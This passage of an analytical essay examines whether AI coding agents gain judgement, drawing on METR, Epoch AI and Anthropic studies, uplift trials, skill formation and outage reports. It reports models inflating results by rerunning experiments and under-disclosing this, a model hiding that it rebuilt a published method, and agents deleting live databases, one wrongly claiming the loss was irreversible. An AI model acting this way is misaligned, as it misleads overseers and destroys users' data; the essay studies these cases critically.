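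A judge that catches nine in ten cheats reduces their share of the rewarded attempts to 29%. But training on its scores makes the cheats it can't recognise more common. A judge that looks reliable at the start of training can therefore become unreliable by the end, so it is important to measure the result with a different tool.

For a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one of these strategies, so adding more kinds of tasks doesn't remove the problem.

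As a rough illustration, suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that fools only that task's tests can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the company spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn a reward only ten times. But working out what the grader checks and satisfying that can still earn a reward 1,000 times, and so can working out what the user needs. As long as the grader rewards both, broader training may produce better judgement, better cheating or some of each.

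### METR's judgement tasks

METR has tested models on work that has no quick reward. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

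Designing an evaluation is a lot like writing a specification. The designer has to decide what counts as success, write a check for it, and think of ways an agent could pass without having the skill. Suppose a model designs a test of whether agents can speed up a slow program, but every run uses the same input. An agent could pass by storing the answer and returning it instantly. The designer's colleagues might spot this flaw, or they might find it only after paying people to do the task and running several agents on it. It could take weeks to learn whether the design was good, and a model in training would need thousands of such judgments.

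Later events may never show whether a philosophical argument was weak, so the best available standard is what thoughtful people think of it. METR seems to value this kind of test, since its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Philosophy is very different from software design, so the result is weak direct evidence about programmers. It is more relevant to whether skill at checkable work carries over to weighing arguments, and suggests that it does so only partly.

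The models are improving, however. Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR's staff found no design useful, so the two findings are consistent only if the bar is lower than usefulness. Perhaps a design can pass by being sound, even if it isn't worth building. It would also help to know how many human proposals the same staff would call useful, since they may be as strict as the maintainers who turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had once merged.

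METR's tests of individual models show a similar unevenness. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had been beyond every public model METR had tested. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the September tests before METR approved the final text.

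Choosing the wrong measure of success is a familiar mistake in programming too. An agent asked to make a website faster might accurately report that it halved the average loading time, even though the slowest pages, the ones customers complain about, are as slow as before.

It may be some time before anyone can plot a trend for judgement like the one for time horizons. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Each data point takes experts' time, and the experts' standards may shift as they see better work.

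### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test which suggests that agents don't always do well when a program can compute the score. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their methods with a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper.

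OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training a lot, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods the model knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest scores. If someone runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. The models' notes show that they knew the reruns would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described some as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.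 Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, though they can't tell how deliberate it was. Either way, a person had to check all of the work.

By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out that had probably seen the human paper in training, but none of them matched it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, which it didn't disclose. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty.

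The models could measure their results throughout this test, but they couldn't try everything. If one trial took 100 of the 3,000 hours, the budget would allow only 30 trials, and the choice of trials would matter far more than it does when tests run in seconds. The AI company Prime Intellect saw something similar when it gave agents a research task with a clear score and no internet access. Models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method. Judgement therefore matters even when the reward is verifiable, because choosing experiments well reduces the number of attempts needed.

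Epoch AI's comparison was also hard on the models, because the human method had worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers with the same 3,000 hours would have found nothing either. A single method is also a small sample, which Owen and Bye acknowledge by planning to repeat the test with others. They say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

### Will judgement follow?

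In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes an influential case that these weaknesses won't limit AI for long. He starts from mathematics, where a proof is right or wrong and a program can often check it. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

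Patel accepts that AI has progressed fastest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and argues that the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so an idea like group theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, and they can test a method by trying it. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

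Patel thinks that AI research can succeed with persistence and wide knowledge, and that the resulting breakthroughs will then supply what today's models lack. This differs from the claim that training on checkable problems directly produces good judgement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that today's models lack basic learning capabilities, which limits how productive they are, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

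Epoch AI's results are some evidence against the first half of his argument, since the models were persistent and knew a great deal but chose poor experiments. The results can't refute it, because they cover only one problem and a company can use far more than 3,000 hours. The argument applies better to some kinds of programming than others. Making a program faster is like AI research in Patel's account, since an agent can try a thousand versions and keep the fastest. Choosing how to divide a payment system into parts is more like founding a branch of mathematics, because the value of the choice depends on what it makes easy later.

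Some evidence also suggests that skills transfer less than the optimists hope. Epoch AI found that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024, but it saw no similar change on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks on which models had no external tools. It suggests that this may be because companies haven't aimed recent reinforcement learning at that set-up. If so, even a modest change in working conditions can limit how far a skill carries over. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The improvement in evaluation design over the past year suggests that skills transfer more readily, unless AI companies trained on similar tasks.

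People who expect judgement to lag can point out that some results arrive slowly. A model could in principle go through more than 50,000 rounds of trial and correction in a year if each test takes ten minutes, but only two if each round is a design decision whose effects take six months to appear. Running many projects in parallel would produce more examples but no extra rounds, and each project would need users with real demands.

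For software, though, companies don't always have to wait to learn how a design holds up, because old repositories record what people built, what they later had to change and which changes they regretted. SWE-CI already replays months of a project's history, and a company could turn thousands of projects into training tasks in the same way. An agent would make an early design decision, handle years of real requests within hours, and be scored on how well the design accommodated them. The requests would mostly be the same whatever design the agent chose, but many of the recorded tests wouldn't work because they call functions that exist only in the human version. Someone would have to rewrite those tests to check only behaviour.

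Replays can't teach an agent what a repository doesn't record, such as why a hospital's staff stopped using a feature that passed all its tests. Agents will therefore probably improve at judging how to organise code sooner than at judging what particular users need. It would be a convincing sign of progress if engineers who played no part in training a model on replays measured the model's code in projects it had never seen and found that the training had made the code easier to extend.

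## Whether programming skill still improves the result

If training is slow to give agents judgement, the people who direct them may be able to supply it. Researchers comparing agents working alone with agents directed by engineers could test whether programming knowledge helps by adding a third group, in which people who can't program direct the same agents. Judges who didn't know which group had produced which software would compare the results, including how well the software handled later changes.

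The LessWrong post *Cyborg evals* proposes plotting the results with and without a person over time, to forecast when people will have nothing left to add. A group of non-programmers would separate knowledge of programming from other things a person brings, such as knowing what the customer wants. With invented scores out of 100, the results could look like this:

| Agent alone | With a non-programmer | With a programmer | What raises the score |
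|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 70 | mostly programming knowledge |
| 40 | 68 | 70 | mostly knowing what is wanted |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | neither |
| 70 | 60 | 70 | neither, and non-programmers do harm |

The last row shows how studies that compare only experts with novices can mislead. Such studies would find a ten-point advantage for experts, even though the agent does just as well when no one intervenes.

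Such a test wouldn't cost much. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 per new model for an engineer and an agent to do 50 tasks of about an hour each. At that rate, three engineers and three non-programmers per task would cost $60,000, plus the judging. Specialists in a valuable field could cost ten times as much. Each published trial covers only part of the comparison.

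### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR's best-known trials compare the same programmers with and without AI. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and their tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The result was surprising at the time, but the models used are now far out of date.

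METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who returned, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained why they didn't trust these figures in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Many developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

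Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided any task that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken.

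Leaving out even a few tasks can badly distort such an estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 37.5% of the total time. If the developer leaves three of the five easier tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 21%, and if they leave out all five, it falls to zero. This is why METR thinks its estimates are too low, and it calls them only very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit has grown since early 2025.

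Even a perfect version of this trial couldn't show how much a programmer contributes when working with AI, because it would only measure how much AI helps the programmer. If a job takes ten hours by hand and five with an agent, the developer is twice as fast with the agent. But the agent might have done the job equally well in the same five hours unsupervised.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoids the recruiting problem by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

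That figure compares two models, each working with a person. The person's contribution would be the difference between these runs and runs by Fable 5 alone on the same script. A programmer probably also adds less to a task like this, where the agent can measure its own progress, than to a design task.

### A robot dog, ten months apart

An Anthropic experiment tested people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone, though it didn't use the same model throughout. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly assigned employees who weren't robotics experts to two teams, one with Claude Opus 4.1 and one with only the internet, and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Opus 4.1 couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

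By June 2026 Anthropic could give most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) compares the times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

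A newer model accounts for most of that difference, so the result doesn't isolate what the people contributed. But non-experts probably couldn't have improved a ten-minute run. Anyone who wanted to understand each step before approving it would mainly have slowed the agent down.

The exception was the last task, a program that makes the robot fetch the ball by itself. The volunteers had failed at it and so did Opus 4.7, which got the robot behind the ball but then controlled it poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded, so expertise made a visible difference only on the task that the agent couldn't do. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do this task too with more time and a better harness. They describe a sequence they have also seen in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally the models can largely do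 the work themselves.

Only two human teams took part, and every task had a result that anyone could see, such as a picture from the robot's camera. Non-experts would find it much harder to notice a hidden fault in payment code.

### Who gets more out of an agent

The largest comparison of experts and novices is an observational study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users typically decided what to do, and Claude decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject of the task.

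Huxiu's *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026) gives some of the figures. One instruction from an expert led to about 3,200 words of output, more than five times as much as one from a novice. The two groups differed most when something went wrong. Experts then reached a verified success in 15% of sessions and novices in 4%, while 19% of novices gave up, against 5% to 7% of experts. (Verified success is a strict standard. Even software engineers reached it in only about 34% of all their sessions, so 4% doesn't mean that the other 96% were failures.)

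Anthropic ignored job titles and rated people's expertise by how precisely they gave instructions for the task at hand, whether they asked for checks, and whether they noticed and corrected Claude's mistakes. An accountant who knows exactly how two ledgers should match can therefore count as an expert without being able to program, so these results are weaker evidence for programming skill than they appear. The rating is also partly circular, since people count as more expert if they correct mistakes successfully.

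Occupation is a better guide to who can program, and success rates differ little by occupation. Huxiu reports that managers had verified success in about 37% of sessions, slightly more often than software engineers, and that every other occupation was within seven percentage points of the engineers.

Engineers may attempt harder tasks than managers do. Suppose engineers succeed at 50% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and managers at 40% and 10%. If only a fifth of the engineers' tasks are easy, they succeed 34% of the time. If nine-tenths of the managers' tasks are easy, they succeed 37% of the time, even though they do worse on both kinds. Only a trial that gave both groups the same tasks could rule this out.

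The blog post *coding agents reward expertise* adds that Anthropic can't see whether the code ever shipped, whether it was worth anything to a business, or whether the user would agree with the automatic verdict. A manager's tool that works at first but breaks within a week would still count as a success. The post interprets the data to mean that agents make programming available to people who know a legal clause or a laboratory protocol well enough to specify the result and check it. Anthropic's data support that fairly well, but they are weak evidence on whether knowing how to program also makes much difference.

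Paxton expects people to look at less and less code, but he thinks the gap between good and poor engineers has never seemed bigger. He partly attributes this to constantly changing tools and processes, which favour people who can adapt quickly. If he is right about the cause, some of the gap should close once the tools stabilise.

### Software by people who don't program

In an interview translated in Huxiu's *Claude Code负责人谈爆发式增长背后的80倍需求与Agent革命* (2026), Cherny says that the winners of a recent Anthropic hackathon included a doctor, an electrician and a carpenter, and that most of them had little programming experience. He also says that someone has built and sold a start-up this way.

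These cases prove that it can be done, but not how often it works, because competitions publicize only their best entries. A hackathon also rewards a working demonstration. The doctor's program would face a harder test when a second clinic started using it and wanted changes.

The evidence is better for people who program a little for their work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March with researchers who hadn't adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Six months after the trial began, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

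Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so some of those projects may still become papers. Many people in the control group also used AI, which narrowed the difference between the groups. For data analysis, 42% of those with Claude Code used AI, compared with 35% of the others. Unlike a hackathon, the trial measured how far ordinary users got, and after six months those with Claude Code had started more work but finished no more than the others. The trial can't show whether better programmers among them would have finished more.

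### What people learn when an agent helps

If programming knowledge still helps, people have to acquire it, and Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) suggests that working with AI can make it harder to learn. In a randomised trial, 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code), some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards.

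*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that people who worked without AI did better on the quiz that followed, by 17% or 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of them did better than the average person who had AI. The assistant made no significant difference to how quickly people finished. The trial had only 52 people, so the true difference in scores could plausibly be anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

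How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The researchers found from screen recordings that participants who asked for explanations and stayed engaged with the problem learned about as much as usual, while those who had the assistant do the work learned less. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners to begin with. If so, telling everyone else to ask for explanations would help less than the recordings suggest.

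Studies outside programming have had mixed results. The review describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was again concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, help improved performance at the time but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations afterwards, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

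People can also misjudge how much they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The helped group's second-phase results overstated what they could do alone. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not account for all of the 11% gap.

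The longest record for programmers comes from Codeforces, a practice and contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looks for signs of AI use in how they practised. For most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill. There was no such link among users who had been on teams for the ICPC or the IOI, the leading contests for university and school students. Among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, those whose practice shifted most towards AI tended to do better in contests without AI.

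One explanation is that AI helps strong students learn. The study favours a selection effect, in which contests that forbid AI filter out people who had used it to avoid learning and leave those who had used it to learn. Under either explanation, two programmers can hand in the same AI-assisted work and differ greatly in what they could do without it.

### Will anyone become an expert?

Lars Faye argues that reliance on AI will stop expertise from forming. People learn to judge code largely by writing it, getting it wrong and finding out why. Agents take over this whole process, starting with the work beginners would do. The people who now direct agents well learned to program before agents existed, so on this argument the industry is relying on expertise that it has stopped replacing.

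The trials give this some support, at least for people who delegate, which is what coding agents are for. Hiring at Anthropic also gives it some support. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise and implementation. Technical expertise may be losing its value, or managers may want the judgement that comes from years of technical work but have nowhere for people to gain that experience.

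Cherny's forecasts imply that programming skill won't be needed. "Everyone codes," he said on a podcast in February, according to Fortune, and he didn't expect everyone to get a programming degree first. If he is right, a shortage of programmers would matter no more than a shortage of people who could write machine code would have in 1960. But the FORTRAN programmers who stopped learning machine code still practiced finding their own mistakes every day, while someone who delegates to an agent may get hardly any of that practice.

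AI could also teach the skill, and teach it better than a busy senior colleague would. The experiment by Contractor and Reyes shows that an assistant can increase what people know when they don't have its help, and an agent will explain the same code repeatedly at any hour. But whether people learn this way depends on their working more slowly than they have to. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before they prompt, read the changes, try to predict what might fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand. This takes time now, but the benefit comes years later, when the engineer may work for a firm that didn't pay for the training. Firms will therefore probably provide less of it than they would collectively like.

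### When correction stops helping

All this matters only for as long as agents gain from being corrected, and that depends on the corrector as well as the agent. A reviewer raises the quality of an agent's work by catching bad changes and lowers it by overruling good ones. If the agent gets a share *a* of its changes right, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the bad ones and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the good ones, then

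net gain = (1 − a) × c − a × f

Take two invented reviewers. A middling one catches half of the bad changes and wrongly overrules 5% of the good ones. An expert catches 80% and overrules 1%. Their effect on the share of changes that end up right, in percentage points, is:

| Agent's changes that are right | Middling reviewer | Expert reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +6.0 | +15.2 |
| 90% | +0.5 | +7.1 |
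| 95% | −2.3 | +3.1 |
| 99% | −4.5 | −0.2 |

The middling reviewer starts to do harm once the agent is right 91% of the time, and the expert once it is right nearly 99% of the time. The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. Both reviewers stay useful for longer where missing a fault does far more harm than rejecting a good change, as in a payment system. If real reviewers are anything like this, a little programming knowledge will lose its value well before deep knowledge does. This would fit Paxton's impression that the gap between good and poor engineers is widening, and the robot experiment, where only the person with real experience had something to add.

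It also makes Faye's problem worse. Every expert was once a middling reviewer, but when the agent is good enough, a company does worse by letting middling reviewers overrule it. The company will keep its experts and have no profitable use for the people who might succeed them.

The shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. If nobody new became an expert from now on and 4% of the present ones retired each year, two-thirds would still be working after ten years and 44% after twenty, though some would be out of practice. Suppose a student needs eight years to become good enough to correct a strong agent. If expert correction no longer improves agents' work by 2030, the student will have learned a skill that nobody pays for, and the lack of new experts won't matter. If it still helps in 2045, companies will need people they should be starting to train now. The danger for software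 is therefore that agents soon become good enough to take beginners' work but still need experts for decades afterwards.

A company can protect itself against that fairly cheaply by having juniors review copies of agents' changes, including some with known faults, before their verdicts count. The juniors would get practice without harming the product, and the company would learn what share of bad changes each of them catches and how many good ones they would have rejected.

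## Outages and the knowledge a company never wrote down

An expert can catch a bad change only if they know what it will do to that specific system. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database while an experienced engineer watched. The engineer later published a detailed account.

### A deleted database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which has taught data and machine-learning engineering to over 100,000 people. Its course platform runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Grigorev manages the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it has created.

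In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, he describes adding a second website to the same Terraform setup to save $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, and he overruled it. Then:

1. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped Claude, but some duplicates already existed.
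2. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's own command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer so that Claude could compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude announced that it would switch to "terraform destroy", which deletes whatever the state file lists. Terraform had created the duplicates, so this seemed sensible to Grigorev, and he let it run. But the file now listed the live course platform.

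Grigorev discovered the deletion when he checked the platform and it was down. The command had deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. He paid for faster AWS support, whose staff found a copy he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so he didn't lack general skill. He knew what the old file described but didn't know that Claude had put it into use, and Claude didn't connect the file's entries with the platform it had to leave alone. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and requires confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline includes an auto-approve command, which skips that step.

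He blames himself. Agents no longer run his Terraform commands, and he reads every plan. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage, and set up a nightly test that restores a backup. Most of these measures would also stop a careless person, and none requires the agent to know more about the platform.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's outages affected far more people, but the public record of them is worse. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a cost calculator that AWS customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon called it user error, saying someone had misconfigured an access role. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its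 39 regions, and that it now requires peer review for access to live systems. Both accounts can be true, because the access settings allowed Kiro to delete the environment but didn't make it do so.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which lasted six hours. The Financial Times saw a briefing note, prepared for a meeting, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent trend of incidents. The note also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the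 internal documents.

In the one incident that Amazon does connect with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Somebody had written the knowledge down, but it was no longer accurate. A colleague who had worked on the system might have known that, but a new employee reading the same page would probably have made the same mistake.

Sometimes the correct information exists and nobody looks at it. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. It told its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that it couldn't undo the deletion. He seems to have believed it, although The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described how to restore an earlier version. Replit recovered the data.

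### Naur's theory of a program

The best-known argument that documents can't carry all of this knowledge is four decades old. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, claims that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text is secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For a program, that means being able to:

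- explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with;
- justify why each part is the way it is;
- see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, so that a change fits the design.

Naur's main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's personal advice. Even so, in several major cases they overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

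Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thinks nobody can rebuild the theory from documents alone, and would rather have a new team write the program again.

In Grigorev's case, the state file listed every server and database, but not that students were using them to finish a course. Naur has this kind of connection between program and world in mind, but a single sentence could have supplied it, such as "This file describes the live course platform, so never delete anything in it." The incident therefore shows only that one document was incomplete, which is a much weaker claim than Naur's. Amazon's wiki fits his argument better, because it takes someone who understands the system to notice that a page is out of date.

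Naur argues that nobody could write the whole theory down because it depends on recognising similarities. A programmer sees that a new request is like an old one, and he says that no set of rules can express this likeness, just as none can express what makes two faces or two tunes alike. But computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing the rules. So even if no manual can hold everything a programmer knows, his argument doesn't show that only people can know it. A more practical difficulty is that one company's system provides few examples to learn from.

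A recent experiment gives Naur some support. *The AI Comprehension Gap Tracks Presence, Not Authorship* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, describes how Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 participants look for bugs planted in short Java methods. Participants reportedly found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had built with a chatbot, and 66.9% in code they were reading for the first time. Being present when the code was written clearly helped, but people with only the text still found two-thirds of the bugs. The methods were tiny compared with Naur's compiler, and nobody used a coding agent.

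### Newcomers, leavers and people who cause outages

Naur's second group consisted of motivated professionals, so his example is evidence about newcomers in general. An agent that misunderstands a design is in much the same position as they were. Naur recommends that newcomers work closely with people who already have the theory. A new engineer remembers what they learn that way, but an agent starts each session with only what its harness loads, so somebody has to save each correction.

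*Knowledge as Code* (2026) uses this weakness to argue against Naur. It argues that the theory must then be kept outside the agents, mainly in the code, where people and programs can inspect, run and verify it. OpenAI's team did something similar when it moved its knowledge into the repository. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-written prose can also express a program's theory.

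Keeping knowledge in people's heads is also risky. If 15% of a team leaves every year, only a fifth of the people who built a program are still there after ten years. Many companies already run programs that are dead in Naur's sense, so the realistic alternative to an agent is often an engineer who never met the people who wrote the code.

People also cause outages, and lists of AI incidents rarely include how many changes agents made without trouble. If agents make 40% of a company's changes and are as careful as its engineers, they will be involved in about 40% of its outages. The published cases can't show whether agents do better or worse than engineers.

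Agents can also read every ticket, message and past change, which no new employee has time to do. But *PRAXIS* (2026) traces failures of coding agents to a lack of tacit knowledge, the kind that experienced people use without stating it. An agent without that knowledge doesn't notice the gap, so it doesn't search for what is missing. The paper proposes extracting such knowledge from agents' past work and showing it to an agent automatically when it reaches the relevant code.

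Experts' decisions may reveal some of the knowledge they can't put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can learn from these decisions and state the underlying knowledge in ordinary language, which can then help novices. In software, the decisions might be years of approved and rejected code changes. If the method works for software, a company could recover some of its unwritten knowledge before the people who hold it retire, but only for the kinds of decisions it has recorded.

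### Recovering the rules of old systems

Old business software is a good test because its programmers have often left and its rules may exist only in the code. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) studied a Visual Basic 6 program that shopping malls have used for over twenty years. Microsoft discontinued Visual Basic 6 in 2008. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, translated 12 of the program's features into C#. It worked from the old source code and written instructions, in one pass per feature, with no human corrections.

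Alves maintains the old system. He listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code by hand, then checked which of them the new code reproduced:

| Complexity of the feature | Rules and operations reproduced | Average cost per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 47% | $10.23 |
| All | 70% | $4.19 |

Of the 100 failures, 94 were features that Claude had left out, although they were in the code it had been given. It had implemented the other six badly. For example, the old program can hold a purchase request until senior staff approve it, and emails them to ask. The new one saves the request but never contacts them. An engineer who reviewed only the new code would see nothing wrong, because no line in it is mistaken. To notice the omission, they would have to know the old program or compare the two.

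On three of the four medium features, Claude reproduced 92% to 95% of the business rules, because the original programmers had kept those rules in well-organised files. On the fourth, where they had scattered the rules through the screen code, it reproduced half. So the organisation of old code affects how much an agent can recover from it, even when the agent has every file.

Judging the result also took knowledge. Claude wrote code to check that no two mobile devices shared an identity number, but nothing in the program ran it. Alves counted this as a failure, while a second engineer, who hadn't taken part in the translation, counted it as a success. The two agreed on 149 of the 160 business rules.

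Agents can probably do better than 70%. All 12 translations together took an hour and cost about $50, so a company could afford many more passes, and newer models have come out since.

Listing an old program's rules may be easier for a model than reproducing them in new code. In *AgentModernize*, Ahmed and Galib (2026) had agents extract the rules from eight made-up programs in the style of old telecom and banking systems, then write new versions. The agents found 92.3% of the rules, but the new programs behaved correctly in only about 23% of tests on average. Most of this work used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so the 23% is weak evidence about current agents.

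The 92.3% also calls for caution because the test covered only rules that were stated in the material or could be inferred from it, which left out anything that only people knew. Each program also had just 12 to 15 rules. Alves and colleagues found about one rule per 225 lines. At that rate, the two parts of the mall system they drew on would contain about 2,300 rules, and an agent that missed 7.7% of them would lose about 180. One of those could resemble the exemption for suspended accounts that Ahmed and Galib saw disappear from a real telecom system after fifteen years, when a translation omitted it but still compiled without errors.

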